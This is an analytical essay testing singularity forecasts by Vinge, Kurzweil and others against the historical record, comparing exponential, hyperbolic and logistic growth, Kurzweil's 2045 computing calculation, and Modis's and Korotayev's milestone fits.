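# Testing the Technological Singularity Forecast Against the Historical Record of Accelerating Change

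## What the singularity forecast claims and which curves it uses

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life in ways we cannot now forecast. The best-known forecasts place it in the first half of the twenty-first century. Some forecasters argue from history that the intervals between major turning points in the history of life and technology have kept shrinking and, if the trend continues, will approach zero within decades. Others base their argument on a mechanism, a machine that can improve its own design. The two arguments often share a name, but they need different evidence.

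### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam wrote that the trend gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His one-sentence account includes no date, curve or cause, and does not mention thinking machines.

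The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a cause for the predicted acceleration. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually cited as 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on how fast technology advanced in earlier centuries.

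Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. He first used the idea in print in an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) set out four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used history only to choose these dates, which he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the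 preceding decades.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made history the main argument for the singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he proposed that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which are used to build the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He applied this law to everything from the first cells to the computer, and treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity at 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept that date.

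### One word, two grounds for belief

By 2009 the word had spread well beyond these uses. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed nine meanings and found three main groups among them: accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the remaining meanings nearly reverses the usual one, defining the singularity as the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thought the careful accounts had more in common than this suggests, and named acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence as their shared features. The term is still used loosely. In July 2026, for example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", yet described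 the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.

Either the historical ground or the mechanical ground could hold without the other. Change might accelerate steadily until resources or discoveries run out, without anyone building a self-improving machine. Machines could also overtake people without any historical acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine ability rises at a constant speed from a very low start, goes largely unnoticed, and then passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability. He also warns that historical data can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion. Such data are relevant to the claim that a large process of acceleration is already under way.

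### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Few singularity authors expect anything literally infinite. Kurzweil wrote that the growth rates in his forecast stay finite, and that the singularity is the "nearly vertical phase" of an exponential, which looks like a break only to people with present abilities. The choice of curve still matters a great deal, because only some curves become infinite at a specific date.

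**Exponential growth** adds a constant percentage per unit of time. If X is the quantity and r the growth rate, then dX/dt = rX, and X(t) = X₀e^(rt), where X₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that grows 1 per cent a year and so doubles about every 70 years, whatever its balance.

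**Hyperbolic growth** has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Its simplest formula is X(t) = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the singular date, at which the formula becomes infinite. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), and each doubling takes half the time remaining before t*. If C = 100 and t* = 100 years, the quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5, while its growth rate rises from 1 per cent a year to 2, 4 and 8 per cent.

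In **logistic growth**, a quantity X follows an S-curve towards a ceiling K. The equation is dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K), with the solution X(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where m is the date of the midpoint. The percentage growth rate starts near r and falls towards zero as X approaches K, although the absolute yearly gain is largest at the midpoint. Sandberg gives a reason to expect this shape for knowledge. If the universe holds a finite stock of useful facts, each new one is harder to find. With a ceiling of 4 and r = 1.33 per cent, a quantity that starts at 1 grows at 1 per cent a year at first, 0.67 per cent at the midpoint in year 82, and 0.23 per cent in year 200.

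All three examples start at 1 and grow at first by 1 per cent a year, so their values can stand side by side:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100.00 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.23 |
| 200 | 7.39 | no value | 3.31 |

The curves are almost indistinguishable after ten years, and any modest error in the data would hide the difference, but after a century they are far apart.

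Sandberg describes both exponential and explosive growth with one equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, where g sets the speed and φ (phi) measures how strongly the quantity X feeds its own growth. Growth is exponential when φ is exactly 1 and follows the simple hyperbola above when φ is 2. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any φ even slightly above 1 produces infinity at a finite date, though that date may be remote. For a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at first by 1 per cent a year, it is 100 years away when φ is 2, 1,000 years when φ is 1.1, and 10,000 years when φ is 1.01.

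Kurzweil's curve lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. He holds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. The result is a double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on Felten's post that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then at 0.1 and then at 1 per cent. Christiano's argument is stronger for the long historical record, because exponential growth has a constant rate and the population growth rate rose a thousandfold. He did not expect the rate to keep rising forever, but a hyperbola can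 fit the past well and still fail before t*. Sandberg compares the infinity at t* to those in theories of gravity, which mark the point where the formula stops applying.

### How the mechanism produces a hyperbola

Good's verbal argument does not specify which curve a self-improving machine would follow. Moravec (1999) derived one in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* under strong simplifying assumptions, including that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor. When a constant number of people do the research unaided, knowledge grows by the same amount each year and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. When computers do all the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, the solution is V = −1/t, a hyperbola with its singular date at t = 0.

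In the case Moravec thought most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace and computers add more and more to their work, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Seven doublings before the singular date, this curve is less than 1 per cent above the exponential that people would have produced unaided. By one doubling before that date, it is twice as high as the exponential. Even good data from the earlier period would look like ordinary exponential growth and give no way of telling what came next, which supports Sandberg's warning about historical data.

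Moravec called his link between knowledge and speed "surely too optimistic" and tried weaker ones. Several of these still produced a singularity at a finite date, but growth was only exponential when speed increased in direct proportion to knowledge. Whether the mechanism produces a singularity therefore depends on the assumed returns to research.

### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee", or point where a long flat stretch turns upwards, though popular accounts often describe one and put the present just before it. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century. On a graph of those hundred years, the value at year 50 is 3 per cent of the full height, the last decade accounts for half of the height, and the line seems to bend somewhere after year 70. On a graph of 200 years, the top of the scale is 1,048,576. The value at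 year 100 is now about a thousandth of the full height, too close to the axis to see. The line seems to bend somewhere after year 170 instead, because the second century repeats the first with every value multiplied by 1,024.

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that the steep part of an exponential graph lies just before the end, wherever the graph ends, so an observer at any date could announce that the singularity was about to happen. The bend in the curve therefore cannot be used to date the singularity. Kurzweil can reply that his threshold comes from the limited speed at which unaided humans can follow events, not from the curve, but then he has to argue for that limit separately. Kelly's objection does not apply to a hyperbola, because t* stays the same however the graph is drawn.

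### Reading logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, not equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is ordinary, an exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A hyperbola still curves upwards, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. Kurzweil charts the number of internet hosts on both kinds of vertical axis. The internet seems to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s on the ordinary axis, but its rise is visible long before that on the logarithmic one.

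Charts of historical milestones usually use logarithmic scales on both axes. The vertical axis shows the interval from each event to the next, and the horizontal axis shows years before the present, so one step might run from a billion years ago to 100 million and the next from 100 million to 10 million. A straight line at 45 degrees on this plot means that each interval is a fixed fraction of the time left until the zero of the horizontal axis. This pattern is hyperbolic acceleration, and its singular date is the date the chart's author chose as zero. Kelly objects that the zero on Kurzweil's milestone chart is always "now", and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar chart in 1800 with the singularity due in 1800. A fair test has to treat the singular date, t*, as unknown and estimate it from the data.

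### Intervals that shrink by a constant factor

Infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time if they shrink fast enough. Suppose the first interval between two milestones lasts 16 years and each later interval is half as long as the one before. Counting from the first milestone, the others fall in years 16, 24, 28, 30, 31 and so on. Each interval covers half the time left until year 32, so the milestones get arbitrarily close to year 32 but never pass it. In general, if the first interval is a and each later one is q times as long as the one before, with q between 0 and 1, the total is a/(1 − q), which here is 16/(1 − ½) = 32.

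In this series the pace of change doubles with every *milestone*, so it grows exponentially with the number of milestones but hyperbolically with calendar time. With R years left until year 32, the next interval lasts R/2 years, so milestones arrive at a rate of 2/R per year, which goes to infinity as R goes to zero. A pace that doubles every *decade*, as Kurzweil claims for the present, grows exponentially with calendar time, and the number of milestones stays finite at every date. The loose phrase "exponentially shrinking intervals" fits both cases, though only the first has an end date.

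The forecast requires the ratio of each interval to the one before it to always stay below 1 by some fixed margin. Intervals can shrink towards zero without leading to a final date. For example, dividing 16 years by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on gives intervals of 16, 8, 5⅓, 4 and 3.2 years, which keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit.

Sandberg reproduces a constant-ratio forecast by the astronomer Gerald Hawkins. It predicts the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental shifts in how people see the world, with each interval a quarter as long as the one before. After a mindstep in 1926, the formula places the next three in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and the dates converge on 2053. Sandberg notes that the formula rests on only five data points.

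## The argument that faster change should already be visible

Hawkins's formula predicted a mindstep in 2021, so people can now check whether one happened. Critics ask the same kind of question about every singularity forecast drawn from history. If a law of acceleration gives a speed of change for 2045, it also gives one for the present, which people can compare with the change they observe.

Princeton CITP's short blog post *How Much Progress?* applies this reasoning to Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Its author calculates that this would require yearly progress to grow by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every ten years. With a constant doubling time, each doubling period adds as much progress as all earlier time. Humanity would then have made as much progress from 1992 to 2002 as from 1,000,000 BC to 1992, which the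 author thinks no reasonable definition of progress allows.

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The singularity forecast rests on a law of accelerating change, read from history.
2. That law implies a definite speed of change for the present.
3. Researchers can measure the present speed and compare it with earlier speeds.
4. The measured speed falls well short of the implied one.
5. So the law is wrong, or the forecast that rests on it is.

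The main test in this argument is a comparison of rates of change. A defender of the forecast can reject any of the four premises, or accept them all and deny that the conclusion follows.

### Kurzweil's doubling every decade

Kurzweil's version of the law is suited to a test of the rate of change because he attached numbers to it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that his models show "we are doubling the paradigm-shift rate every decade". By a paradigm shift he means a change in the basic technical approach to a task, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He treats the rate of these shifts as the overall rate of technical progress, and he measures progress in units of one year's progress at the 2000 rate.

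If the speed in 2000 is 1, the speed in year t is 2^((t − 2000)/10). The progress between two dates is the area under that curve, which equals 14.43 (10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) times the difference between the final and initial speeds. In 1900 the speed was 1/1,024, so the twentieth century had 14.43 × (1 − 1/1,024), or about 14 years of progress. At the end of December 2026, 27 years after the start of 2000, the speed is 2^2.7, or about 6.5, and the progress since 2000 is 14.43 × 5.5, or about 79 years. If this law holds, the world has changed about five and a half times as much since 2000 as it did in the whole twentieth century.

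Kurzweil's own figures are rounder, and one of them changed between his 2001 essay and the book:

| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Smooth doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the twentieth century | about 25 years (2001), about 20 years (2005) | 14 years |
| Progress in the twenty-first century | about 20,000 years | 14,760 years |
| Time after 2000 to make 100 years of progress | 25 years | 30 years |
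| Time after 2000 to make 20 years of progress | 14 years (by 2014) | 12.5 years |
| Time to make the next 20 | 7 years (by about 2021) | 6.6 years |

Most of the gaps seem to come from rounding by decades. If each decade runs at its final speed throughout, the twentieth century comes to just under 20 years of progress (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), the twenty-first comes to 20,460, and the first 100 years of progress after 2000 take exactly 25 calendar years. The steps of 14 and 7 years do not fit this shortcut, which would give 10 and 5. They are also slightly slower than the smooth curve, so a critic who uses them is being generous to Kurzweil. Even so, they put a twentieth century's worth of change between 2000 and 2014, and another between 2014 and about 2021. The actual twentieth century took people from horse-drawn transport to the Moon and brought antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the computer.

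*Appendix L*, Bess's online supplement on Kurzweil, treats the 14 and the 7 as the start of a series in which each step is half the last, and calls the result absurd. Such a series would indeed end in 2028, but doubling every decade does not require one. Equal portions of progress would take about 14, 7, 4.7, 3.5 and 2.8 years. These are close to 14 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a series of that kind has no final date.

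The constant ten-year doubling is also the milder reading of Kurzweil's claim. Under the double exponential in his 2001 essay, the doubling time would since have dropped below ten years, and the speed at the end of 2026 should be more than 6.5.

### Different laws give different speeds for the present

A defender can reply that the decade figure describes only the recent past. Kurzweil writes "right now doubling every decade", and his account of earlier times needs a much longer doubling time. In the essay he says a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and only a few years in 2001. That is a speed-up of perhaps fifty times in a thousand years, or one doubling every 180 years on average. Doubling every ten years over the same period would have multiplied the speed by 2^100.

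This reply refutes the Princeton post's most striking comparison. If growth was slower in the past, more progress came before 1992 than a ten-year doubling time implies, so one decade's progress no longer matches that of a million years. But the comparison between neighbouring decades still holds. There should have been about twice as much progress from 1992 to 2002 as from 1982 to 1992.

The shape of the curve is a harder problem for the critic. Kurzweil's milestone chart, with its nearly straight line on two logarithmic axes, suggests hyperbolic growth, which implies a different present speed from his ten-year doubling. Here is what several laws imply, each with a speed of 1 in 2000 and with progress in years at that speed:

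| Assumed law | Speed at the end of 2026 | Progress, 2000 to 2026 | Progress, 2000 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 1.0 | 27 | 100 |
| Doubling every 30 years | 1.9 | 37 | 390 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 2.5 | 45 | 890 |
| Doubling every 10 years | 6.5 | 79 | 14,760 |
| Hyperbola with t* = 2045 | 2.5 | 41 | infinite by 2045 |

A hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2045 and an exponential that doubles every 20 years give the same speed for the end of 2026. A perfect measurement of 2.5 at that date would refute Kurzweil's ten-year doubling, but it would not show whether the century will bring 890 years of progress or a singularity in 18 years. A single measurement of the present speed therefore cannot test acceleration in general. A critic needs a curve and constants that a forecaster specified in advance, as Kurzweil did.

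Doubling times matter for the same reason. A defender who responds to a disappointing measurement by lengthening the doubling time from 10 years to 20 can still claim that change is accelerating, but the forecast for the century falls from nearly 15,000 years of progress to fewer than 900.

### Measuring the speed of change

Progress in general has no agreed unit. The Princeton post expresses uncertainty about what Kurzweil meant by the word and assumes that it had to do with knowledge, understanding or well-being. Kurzweil says the quantities growing in his milestone charts are "order and complexity", and elsewhere he applies the law to the amount of human knowledge and the size of the economy. These could grow at quite different speeds. If nobody can measure the speed of progress, the critic can't show that it has fallen short of the forecast, and Kurzweil has no evidence that it doubled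 in any earlier decade.

Choosing a substitute measure beforehand and applying it the same way before and after 2000 avoids this problem. Kurzweil supplied one when he wrote that the time a paradigm shift takes is halving every decade. The caption to his chart gives 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If that was the normal spacing around 1990, events of the same importance should be arriving about every 13 months by the end of 2026. The physicist Theodore Modis, who drew up the canonical milestones, made a similar objection, arguing that expected milestones had failed to arrive.

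If a measure does show a shortfall, Kurzweil could reply, as he argues in the 2001 essay, that people adapt to a faster pace and soon take it for normal. The common feeling that life has not become six times more eventful since 2000 would then be poor evidence. People may also need decades to see which events mattered, which would make any recent period seem less eventful. Both points weaken the evidence from impressions and hastily made lists, but they have less force against a comparison made with equal hindsight, such as one between how observers in 2000 ranked the developments since 1973 and how observers at the end of 2026 rank those since 2000. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the 27 years before 2000 hold about 12 years of progress and the 27 years after it hold 79. That predicted ratio of 6.5 to 1 should be visible even if the measurements are wrong by a factor of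 two or three.

A defender might also deny the shortfall by pointing to computing. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing power for a given price was doubling about every year, but he treated this as a separate trend, faster than the general rate of innovation. A field chosen because it is changing fast cannot represent technological change as a whole, just as aircraft speeds alone could not refute the law. Testing for a shortfall requires a range of measures chosen without regard to their results.

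### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

The first premise looks like the safest of the four, since Kurzweil devotes so much of his case to history. Yet the year 2045 does not come from the milestone chart. He uses the chart to argue that acceleration has been continual, and obtains the date from a forecast of how much computing power the world will buy. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation. Its main steps are:

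1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. Yearly spending on computing, more than $10¹¹ when Kurzweil wrote, will reach $10¹² by 2030. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so the world will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. (Kurzweil allows 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.) The computing power added each year in the early 2030s will therefore match the capacity of the whole species.
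4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects intelligence to exceed humanity's capacity a billionfold. He does not date it to the early 2030s because he thinks merely matching that capacity is not a profound enough expansion of intelligence.

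The last step requires computing to become a billion times cheaper in about 13 years. That is roughly thirty halvings in price, or one about every five months. At the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005, one doubling a year, the step would take about thirty years and move the date to the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on his claim that the growth rate of computing keeps rising. The date is also less exact than it looks, because the 2001 essay has $1,000 buying the capacity of the human race around 2049, although it sets that capacity at 2 × 10²⁶.

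AI Impacts questions the choice of a billion. If machines as capable as all humanity appear each year in the early 2030s, it is unclear why the disruption should wait until the mid-2040s. A billionfold excess makes more sense as an upper limit by which something drastic should have happened. The forecast also depends on software, since Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone will not produce intelligence. He expects researchers to learn the necessary methods by scanning and modelling the brain. He argues that this knowledge is growing exponentially, but never gives a timeline showing that it will arrive in time. The publisher's description of his 2024 book keeps the 2045 date, which he first derived from the billionfold threshold, but refers to people connecting their brains to AI and raising their intelligence a millionfold.

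A shortage of recent milestones does not change any of the numbers in this calculation. The forecast date of 2045 could shift with the price of computing, the amount spent on it, the estimate of the brain's capacity or the choice of threshold. The price can be checked long before 2045, because the 2001 essay forecasts that $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, around 2023.

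The law of accelerating returns still supports one assumption behind Kurzweil's date, that a new computing technology will always take over when the current one runs out. He accepts that every chip technology follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. In 2001 he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them. His other evidence for the assumption is the four earlier changes of technology that he counts in the history of computing. Without the law, he could still extrapolate from a century of computer prices, but he would have much less reason to expect the trend to survive the next change.

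### The intelligence explosion as a separate claim

Good's argument does not use a historical law. This is easy to check because the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated it formally in *The Singularity*. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), AI+ soon after that (within decades), and AI++ soon after AI+ (again within decades). Each premise holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban, that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

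None of the premises is about how fast the world changed in the past. Good's point about machines that design better machines supports the last step. For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning to simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He appeals here to the general progress of science and technology, but his argument requires only that progress continue, even at a constant speed.

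Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once machines as capable as people do that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, and the next six months. The whole series takes four years. The intervals shrink by a constant factor, as they do between Hawkins's mindsteps, but here the factor comes from the designers' rising speed rather than the spacing of past events. This acceleration starts only when machines take over the design work, so if they did so in 2035, the model would not predict unusual change in 2010 or 2026.

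Slow change today is therefore only weak evidence against this claim. An observation counts against a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis made it unlikely, and Good's argument would lead us to expect ordinary growth before the machines take over. Slow change is stronger evidence against a smooth historical law, which requires faster change in every decade, including those before any such machine exists. It is also weak evidence against some forecasts based on history. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, reads the past as a series of steady growth eras with abrupt jumps between them, so a steady period before a jump is normal.

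Kurzweil's theory includes both a law of accelerating change and an intelligence explosion. In a question-and-answer text on *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes the merging of people with their technology as only a precursor to the singularity, which comes when machines redesign themselves too fast for unaided humans to follow. In the book, self-improving machines allow the earlier acceleration to continue once it becomes too fast for human minds, so he does not treat them as a break with the past. If change stayed at its 2000 speed until 2040 and an intelligence explosion then began, Kurzweil's law would be wrong even though Good was right about the mechanism.

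Given that possibility, critics who refute the law remove one reason to expect a singularity but do not show that none will come. The rate test can directly refute only forecasts about years already past, such as Kurzweil's prediction of equal portions of progress by 2014 and 2021.

The historical record still has some bearing on an intelligence explosion. People who expect one often use past trends to estimate when it will start, and a slower record would push that date back. Chalmers distrusts the hardware trend for this purpose because he thinks the main obstacle is finding the right algorithms. The record is also evidence about the returns to research. If scientists have needed more and more effort for each advance, self-improving machines may too, and Moravec's equations show how much depends on that. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues on this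 ground that the intelligence explosion rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for doubt. He disputes that self-improving systems would *quickly* become many times more intelligent than people, a claim that could be false even if history had accelerated exactly as Kurzweil says. Measuring how AI research speeds up as machines do more of it would test that claim much more directly than counting past milestones.

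## The milestones that should have arrived since 1995

Counting milestones directly tests the historical law, because regularly shrinking intervals determine when the next milestones should arrive. Modis (2012), who rejects the singularity, ran this test in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* on the canonical milestones he first published in 2002. Kurzweil, who predicts the singularity, used the same milestones for one of his charts.

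### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis collected fifteen timelines of the great turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity, containing 302 events in total. He sorted the events into a histogram with logarithmic time buckets, so a bar near the present covers decades and one in the remote past covers billions of years. The events bunched into peaks, and each peak became a milestone, dated at roughly the average of its events' dates. The first is the Big Bang, which he puts at 15.5 billion years ago. The twenty-eighth combines the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome. He dates it to 1995, five years before 2000, which he takes as the present.

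Modis is frank about the quality of his data. Only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" was the only dated timeline that ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others came from specialists who covered their own periods, which gives some periods more weight than others. The test below uses the list as it stands and does not address whether recency bias shaped it.

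### Change as the inverse of an interval

Dates alone do not measure change, so Modis adds a definition and an assumption. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all the milestones on the list, being of the greatest importance, are about equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔTᵢ is the time from milestone i to milestone i + 1, the change that milestone i brings is

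ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ

With I set at 1, the Industrial Revolution scores 1/123, or 0.008, because the next milestone came 123 years later. That milestone, which covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, scores 1/50, or 0.020. The cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA scores 1/45, or 0.022.

The Internet has no score yet, because its score depends on when the next milestone arrives. A next milestone in 2009 would have given the Internet a score of 1/14, and one in 2033 would give it 1/38, although the Internet that people used in 2000 is the same in both cases. The formula therefore restates the intervals between milestones, which represent amounts of change only under the assumption that all milestones are equally important.

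### Two curves and their dates

Modis fitted two curves to the 27 scores that he could calculate. He plotted them against milestone number, not calendar date, because the recent events crowd together too densely for an ordinary time axis. One curve is an exponential. The other is the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly gains of logistic growth, rising to a peak and then falling symmetrically. Each forecast score gives the length of an interval, and the intervals added together give dates:

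| Milestone | Exponential fit | Years since the previous one | Logistic fit | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 14 | 2033 | 38 |
| 30 | 2015 | 6.5 | 2078 | 45 |
| 31 | 2018 | 3.1 | 2146 | 68 |
| 32 | 2020 | 1.5 | 2270 | 124 |
| 33 | 2021 | 0.7 | 2515 | 245 |

In the exponential forecast, each score is 2.1 times the one before, so each interval is a little under half as long as the last. Such a series converges on an end date, as Hawkins's mindsteps do, and the values in the table give a date of about 2021. Modis writes that this curve gives a new milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. He adds that the method is so crude that the date could be wrong by more than twenty years.

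Modis treats this curve as equivalent to Kurzweil's doubling every ten calendar years, but the curve is a hyperbola with a singularity in the early 2020s, and Kurzweil's law is slower. A failure of the curve therefore counts against the hyperbola but much less against Kurzweil's law.

The bell curve peaks in the mid-1990s, at the twenty-eighth milestone, and afterwards the intervals lengthen roughly as they had shrunk. Modis's reason for expecting a peak comes from physics. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024, first published in 2022) compares history to cream poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before anyone stirs it and once the mixture is uniform, but complicated in between. By analogy, complexity should rise and then fall while entropy, or disorder, climbs an S-curve towards its ceiling. Even if the analogy holds, the date of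 the peak comes entirely from the fit.

### Five missing milestones or one late one

In 2012 Modis conceded that the two curves fit the data almost equally well. The bell curve fit a little better and agreed better with the last point, but he called these "weak arguments" and gave more weight to the forecasts. A milestone had been due in 2009, and three years later he could see no obvious candidate. He did not think it was too soon to tell, because people had recognized the importance of the Internet while it was spreading, and that of nuclear energy long before anyone produced it.

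In a 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that milestones had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that "we have seen none". (The first date is a year earlier than in his table.) In his 2022 paper, he raised the number of expected milestones to five and said none had been observed. He wrote that there had been many smaller innovations but nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

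Counting five missing milestones overstates the failure. On the fitted curve, the pace depends on how many milestones have already happened, so milestone 30 cannot be due until milestone 29 has arrived. The exponential fit therefore got one interval wrong. That interval should have lasted about 14 years, but if nothing since 1995 counts as a milestone, it has lasted nearly 32 so far, or 2.3 times as long.

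The present wait is unusually long by the standards of this curve, but it has a precedent. Running the exponential backwards through the list gives an expected length for each of the 27 earlier intervals, and only one of them overshot by more. That was the interval between the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans, which is 4.4 million years on the curve and 11.5 million on the list. The present wait is therefore weaker evidence against the curve than five failed predictions in a row would be.

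### The weight of the last interval

Before 1995 the two curves differ at one data point. The exponential fit gives 29 years for the interval that began in 1950, which actually lasted 45. Modis points out that he could drop the Big Bang and the Milky Way, or everything before humans, without changing the curves much. This is true because the old scores are tiny. The position of the bell curve's peak depends instead on the few most recent scores, and most of all on the last one.

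The six most recent intervals in the list are 997, 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Modis reads the drop of 10 per cent from 50 to 45 years as acceleration coming to an end, but the intervals also shortened by about 10 per cent from 997 to 901 years, and the next was only about a third as long. Further back, the intervals barely shortened from 80 to 75 million years and again from 11.9 to 11.5 million years, and each time the next interval was between a quarter and just over a third as long.

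The last three intervals in the list (123, 50 and 45 years) especially resemble the three that led up to the Renaissance (2,470, 997 and 901 years), with almost identical proportions. Modis expects the next interval to be 38/45 of the last. A sixteenth-century observer who reasoned the same way would have forecast a wait of about 760 years, but the Industrial Revolution came after 316.

The dates of the clusters are also too imprecise to decide between the two curves. The milestone at 1950 covers the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. If its date moves to 1955, the last two intervals become 55 and 40 years, which is a clear shrinkage. If it moves to 1945, they become 45 and 50 years, and change was already slowing before 1995. Modis had only these data in 2002, so he was right to look to later events.

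### Korotayev's fit in calendar time

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same list by a different method. Andrey Korotayev, who works on mathematical models of history in Moscow, left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil had done, which left 27 milestones. He took the inverse of each interval as the number of milestones per year at that time, and plotted it against the years remaining before a singular date. He did not choose that date in advance but searched for the one that gave the best fit. The result, after he rounded an exponent of 1.003 to 1, was

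rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. Each time the distance to 2029 falls to a tenth, milestones come ten times as often. The formula gives about one milestone per billion years two billion years ago, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per century around 1829.

When he republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) reported that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the data (R² = 0.999). An exponential in calendar time accounts for only 28 per cent, so Kurzweil is plainly wrong to call the pattern in his own chart's data exponential.

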